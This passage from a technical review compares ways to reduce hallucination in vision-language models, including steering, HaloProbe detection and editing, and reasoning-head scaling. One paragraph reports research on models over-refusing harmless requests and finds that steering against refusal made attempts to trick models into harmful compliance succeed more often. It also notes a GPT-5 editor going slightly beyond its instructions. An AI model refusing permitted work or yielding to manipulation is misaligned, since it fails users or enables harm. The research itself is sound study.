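These averages probably mix two kinds of damage, a few captions that loop until they reach the token limit and increased repetition in ordinary captions. The limit was 512 tokens, so a caption that reaches it is about 420 tokens longer than average. Five or six such captions would explain the whole increase in length and much of the increase in the longest repeated sequence. They would explain only about a sixth of the rise in RE-2 and even less of the lost vocabulary, so ordinary captions must have become more repetitive too. Reporting how many captions hit the limit would help separate the two effects.

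Zohrabi and colleagues do not name the intervention or give its strength, so the figures don't apply to attention interventions in general. In the AdaIAT paper's own tests, for example, the method did not reduce the variety of words.

Short answers can break down as well. When Chan and colleagues moved attention away from the system tokens in the last quarter of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no". Many outputs were probably neither word, since otherwise the model would have confirmed 30% of the false statements and only 11% of the true ones. The researchers also found that moving more than 30% of a source's attention in all heads at once tended to make the model collapse.

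### Why the text breaks down

Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that interventions push hidden states outside the range that occurred in training. Later layers learned to process ordinary states, so their response to unusual ones is unpredictable. Attention heads also have several functions, so a change meant to improve visual grounding can disturb their other functions.

This is plausible, but they don't measure the hidden states. A simple check would compare steered states with ordinary ones along the direction of the change:

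$$d=\frac{u\cdot x'-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x'$ is the modified hidden state, $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $u\cdot x$ in unmodified captions. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, adding $2u$ moves an average state four standard deviations from the mean. VISTA restores the state's original length, which prevents unusual lengths, but the state can still point in an unusual direction.

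Zhong and colleagues attribute the loops to reduced attention to the text already written, which doesn't require unusual states. One could test this by raising attention to the image by the same amount in two ways, taking it either from attention sinks or from the written text. If loops appeared only when it was taken from the text, theirs would be the better explanation.

Always choosing the most probable word tends to produce loops, because no random choice breaks them. Zohrabi and colleagues claim that it usually suppresses repetition, and argue that the loops must therefore come from distorted internal states. The comparison still shows that the intervention made repetition worse, because both versions chose words this way.

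### Scoring words from outside

Zohrabi and colleagues propose a remedy, HaloProbe, that reads the model's internal signals without changing them. It estimates whether each object the model mentions is in the image and uses the estimate to choose or edit text.

The estimate combines two small networks. One reads the signals described earlier and learns from equal numbers of real and hallucinated words at each position. Its output is $f$. The other learns the natural risk from position and repetition alone, and its output is $g$. The probability that the object is real is

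$$p=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal evidence slightly favours a real object, with $f=0.6$. For an early word with $g=0.9$, the result is 0.93. For a late word with $g=0.3$, the result is 0.39, so HaloProbe flags the word as a hallucination.

These estimates can guide a form of beam search. The model writes five alternative continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and HaloProbe keeps the one with the lowest score

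$$S=n_{\text{hal}}+p_{\text{hal}}-0.1\,(n_{\text{corr}}+p_{\text{corr}})$$

where each $n$ counts the flagged or accepted objects and each $p$ adds up the detector's confidence in those decisions. A continuation with one flagged object (confidence 0.8) and three accepted ones (total confidence 2.7) scores 1.23. One that names a single accepted object with confidence 0.9 scores −0.19 and wins. A flagged object counts about ten times as much as an accepted one, so the rule prefers a sparse description to a risky one.

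The other option is to edit the finished caption. HaloProbe puts a dollar sign before each flagged object, then prompts GPT-5 to remove only the marked objects and smooth the grammar where necessary. In the published examples, GPT-5 went slightly beyond these instructions, dropping a remark that a police officer was ensuring public safety and shortening a sentence about the cosy setting of a cake.

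### How the remedies compare

Zohrabi and colleagues give these scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is an estimate that treats one minus CHAIR-i as the precision in F1.

| Method | Way of choosing words | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 | Implied recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Most probable | 51.6 | 15.2 | 75.1 | 67 |
| PAI | Most probable | 34.5 | 9.1 | 76.0 | 65 |
| Jiang and colleagues' rule | Most probable | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 | 64 |
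| HaloProbe with GPT-5 editor | Most probable | 17.6 | 5.2 | 75.2 | 62 |
| Unmodified | Beam search | 52.0 | 15.6 | 74.6 | 67 |
| PAI | Beam search | 33.5 | 9.4 | 75.8 | 65 |
| HaloProbe | Its own beam search | 25.2 | 7.2 | 76.1 | 64 |

With the editor, HaloProbe beats the rule from Jiang and colleagues by 7.4 points. Without it, the two methods differ by one caption out of 500. HaloProbe's lead over the best attention intervention therefore depends on the editor. The same detector and editor could also correct captions written under an intervention. Comparing those with corrected captions from the unchanged model would show whether the intervention adds anything.

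The score of 25.0 for the rule from Jiang and colleagues also comes from their own paper, as do most other competitors' scores. Zohrabi and colleagues reran only PAI and excluded published results whose baselines did not match their own. However, Wang and colleagues measured 32.1 for the same rule, so the copied score may make it look too strong.

HaloProbe also has an advantage over PAI, because its detector was trained on CHAIR labels for MSCOCO images and its results were then scored with CHAIR on other MSCOCO images. PAI uses no labelled examples. The captioning results do not show how well HaloProbe's detector handles objects that CHAIR cannot recognise.

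An editor that only deletes cannot add an object the model missed. GPT-5, used as such an editor, gives the lowest hallucination score, but it removed about 0.6 real objects for every false one, compared with 0.4 for PAI and 0.3 for HaloProbe's beam search, by the estimate used earlier for CEI and other methods.

The markers clearly affect the edited captions. When Zohrabi and colleagues replaced the position and repetition features with noise, captions edited by GPT-5 had a CHAIR-s of 37.4 instead of 17.6. Without the attention features, it was only 20.0, which is surprising because the detector itself becomes much worse. Perhaps the detector then relies more on position, so that late objects are removed whether or not they are real. This would lower CHAIR-s much as stopping early does. F1 scores would help test this, but the comparison includes only CHAIR scores.

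On yes/no questions, HaloProbe is just a trained classifier that can overrule the model's answer. It raised accuracy on POPE's MSCOCO questions from 86.8% to 90.7%. The share of present objects correctly confirmed rose from 79% to 88%, but the reported precision implies that the share of absent objects wrongly confirmed also rose, from about 5% to 7%.

### Newer models have less to gain

Zohrabi and colleagues also tested HaloProbe on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which hallucinate much less than LLaVA-1.5. The table gives CHAIR-s before and after:

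| Model | GPT-5 editor | HaloProbe's beam search |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 → 17.6 | 52.0 → 25.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 → 16.6 | 34.6 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 → 12.2 | 25.8 → 15.6 |

HaloProbe still halves or nearly halves the score without lowering F1. On InternVL3.5, beam search does slightly better than the editor. Smaller effects are harder to confirm on these models. A method that removes a quarter of hallucinated captions lowers CHAIR-s by 12.9 points on LLaVA-1.5 but by 6.2 on Qwen3-VL, which is near the smallest change a typical test with 500 captions can detect.

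Zohrabi and colleagues did not test any competing interventions on these two models. In other groups' tests, CAI reduced hallucination in Qwen3.5-4B, but PAI did not raise accuracy on POPE's popular questions for either InternVL3.5-8B or Qwen3-VL-8B.

Chan and colleagues provide a clear case of an intervention that hardly carries over. Taking attention from system tokens, which had helped LLaVA-1.5-7B on most of their benchmarks, had almost no effect in Qwen2-VL-7B:

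| Benchmark | Unmodified (%) | System to image and question (%) | Question to image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 89.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| HallusionBench | 69.1 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| MME | 86.6 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| NaturalBench | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.7 |
| SugarCrepe | 77.1 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Winoground | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The largest gain, on HallusionBench, is two or three questions out of 951. Taking attention from system tokens changes almost nothing, so it gives little evidence that attention to those tokens causes errors in this model. Chan and colleagues count the result as support for their account because this intervention does less harm than moving attention from the question to the image.

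They suggest that Qwen2-VL allocates attention more efficiently because its developers trained the image encoder and language model together. A simpler possibility is that Qwen2-VL no longer says "yes" too often. The intervention would then have little to correct if it mainly makes a model more likely to say "no". They report only accuracy for Qwen2-VL, and its yes-rates would help decide between these explanations.

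Model size also matters within the LLaVA family. The proportional transfer gave LLaVA-1.5-13B no consistent benefit, but moving all system attention to the image raised its accuracy from 50.9% to 61.3% on HallusionBench and from 68.4% to 74.4% on SugarCrepe. A larger model may therefore need a different destination for the attention, not only different layers.

### Models that reason at length

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. An error can then come from misreading the image or from losing track of what an earlier step established. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, try to correct both. They sort attention heads by depth and by the share of attention $S_v$ that each gives to the image:

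$$\text{perception: } l\le l_{\text{perc}},\ S_v\ge\tau_{\text{perc}}\qquad\text{reasoning: } l\ge l_{\text{reas}},\ S_v\le\tau_{\text{reas}}$$

The method multiplies the outputs of perception and reasoning heads by fixed factors. It does not scale the other heads, and the attention weights within each head stay the same. In Ocean-R1, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, perception heads are in layers 1 to 7, and at least 22% of their attention goes to the image. The method increases their outputs by 16%. Reasoning heads are in layer 3 or later, and at most 1% of their attention goes to the image. The method increases their outputs by 30%.

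The rule is not enough to justify the names. A head that gives the image less than 1% of its attention might support reasoning, or it might attend almost entirely to the first token and contribute very little. Because the "reasoning" layers begin at layer 3, the chosen settings also do not divide the model into early perception and late reasoning.

Lu and colleagues tested three reasoning models on five benchmarks. Accuracy before and after was as follows:

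| Benchmark | Kimi-VL-Thinking (%) | Ocean-R1 (%) | R1-Onevision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.5 → 69.8 | 54.6 → 59.3 | 59.9 → 60.1 |
| MathVision | 56.2 → 60.5 | 20.1 → 26.0 | 33.5 → 39.1 |
| HallusionBench | 64.8 → 68.2 | 49.4 → 53.6 | 58.3 → 60.8 |
| MMStar | 59.8 → 66.5 | 45.2 → 50.8 | 56.3 → 58.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.3 → 69.7 | 59.8 → 66.5 | 68.5 → 69.5 |

The average gain is 4.2 points, and a test on HallusionBench took 103 seconds instead of 101. The gains on MMStar stand out because Fazli and colleagues found that six methods for reducing hallucination mostly lowered accuracy on that benchmark, although they tested older models.

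Strengthening only one group of heads sometimes lowered accuracy. On MathVision, strengthening only the reasoning heads lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy from 33.5% to 29.6%, while strengthening both groups raised it to 39.1%. In Kimi-VL, however, strengthening only the reasoning heads worked better (62.8%) than strengthening both groups (60.5%). Models may therefore need different settings.

The best layer boundaries also depend on the task. For Ocean-R1, the best starting layer for reasoning heads was between 2 and 5 on SEED-Bench, but near 10 on MathVision. Lu and colleagues describe the transition between perception and reasoning as gradual and task-dependent.

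They tried more than 150 boundary settings and chose one using results from three of the test benchmarks, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Even if none of 150 settings had a real effect, the best would appear to gain about three points on a 1,500-question test in which 20% of answers change, assuming independent errors. But picking a lucky setting cannot easily explain improvements in all fifteen comparisons. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen heads would be a useful control, since a small general increase in head outputs might help by itself.

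It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from fewer hallucinations. Only one of the five benchmarks, HallusionBench, is designed mainly to test for them. The researchers inspected 200 hallucinations by hand and attributed 16% to perception, 20% to reasoning and about 10% to both, which leaves more than half unexplained.

### Side effects on related behaviour

Steering can damage a behaviour closely related to the one it improves, even when the text stays fluent. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this in four text-only models with up to eight billion parameters. They distinguish effects on general ability, on a related behaviour under normal conditions, and on that same behaviour under misleading conditions.

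One experiment steered models to follow a supplied passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as one naming the wrong winner of the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The related behaviour was answering from memory without a passage. In the misleading condition, the model received a passage on the same topic that did not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 winner.

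The table shows the effect of adding the mean-difference vector. The second column gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage, and the other two give the percentage that matched the original answer.

| Model | Follows a contradicting passage | Correct without a passage | Correct with an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
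| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The models got better at following the passage and answered nearly as well from memory without one, but they became much easier to distract. The other four steering methods had the same weakness. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady, so standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The training examples for these vectors even included questions without a passage, to protect the models' ability to answer from memory.

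A second experiment steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models still refused most openly harmful requests, but attempts to trick them into complying worked more often. With the mean-difference vector, the share of safe responses to such attempts fell from 55% to 27% in Llama-3.1-8B. Goyal and Daumé found that these attempts produced hidden states close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to these attempts.

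Studies of text models report related failures. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering that seemed to repair reasoning often just pushed the model toward the same label on every question, much like a general shift toward "no" in yes/no tests. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

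Steering toward the image could have a similar side effect, though these experiments do not test for it. It could be tested by asking the steered model factual questions without an image, then repeating them with a related but irrelevant image, such as a photograph of Sydney beside a question about the capital of Australia. If the model answers correctly without the photograph but says "Sydney" with it, the vector has made the model rely on images even when they do not answer the question.

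### When to steer, check or retrain

The best remedy depends partly on where the correct information is. If the image tokens contain the evidence but the model underuses it, steering may help. If the vision encoder never captured a small object, changing attention cannot recover it, and an editor can only remove whatever the model wrote instead. Retraining the encoder or choosing a better model is then more promising.

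Checking afterwards suits text that people read only after it is finished, especially when a false detail is worse than a missing one. Huang notes that a local revision preserves more of an answer that is correct apart from one unsupported detail. However, a model that checks its own claims may repeat its original mistake because it draws on the same knowledge. For a commercial model whose internal signals are inaccessible, the checker has to examine the image independently, for example with an object detector. HaloProbe in its current form can't check such a model because it needs the model's attention weights and word scores.

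Steering makes more sense when readers must see the text as the model writes it, or when an early error would mislead the rest of a long answer. It requires access to the model's internal computation. It also needs testing on the user's own task before use, since the same setting may help one model and do nothing for another. Unlike retraining, it is easy to switch off for requests where it does harm.

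Retraining is worth considering when the same error affects many requests, enough labelled examples are available and the model will stay in use for a long time. It takes more computation at the start but need not slow the model down later. If training takes $T$ hours of computation and steering adds a fraction $r$ to the computation needed to run the model, retraining uses less computation overall after $T/r$ hours of ordinary use. With 100 hours of training and a 25% steering overhead, this happens after 400 hours. The retrained model needs the same checks for damage because training can also have unintended effects, such as the shorter captions from Sandhu and colleagues' adapter.
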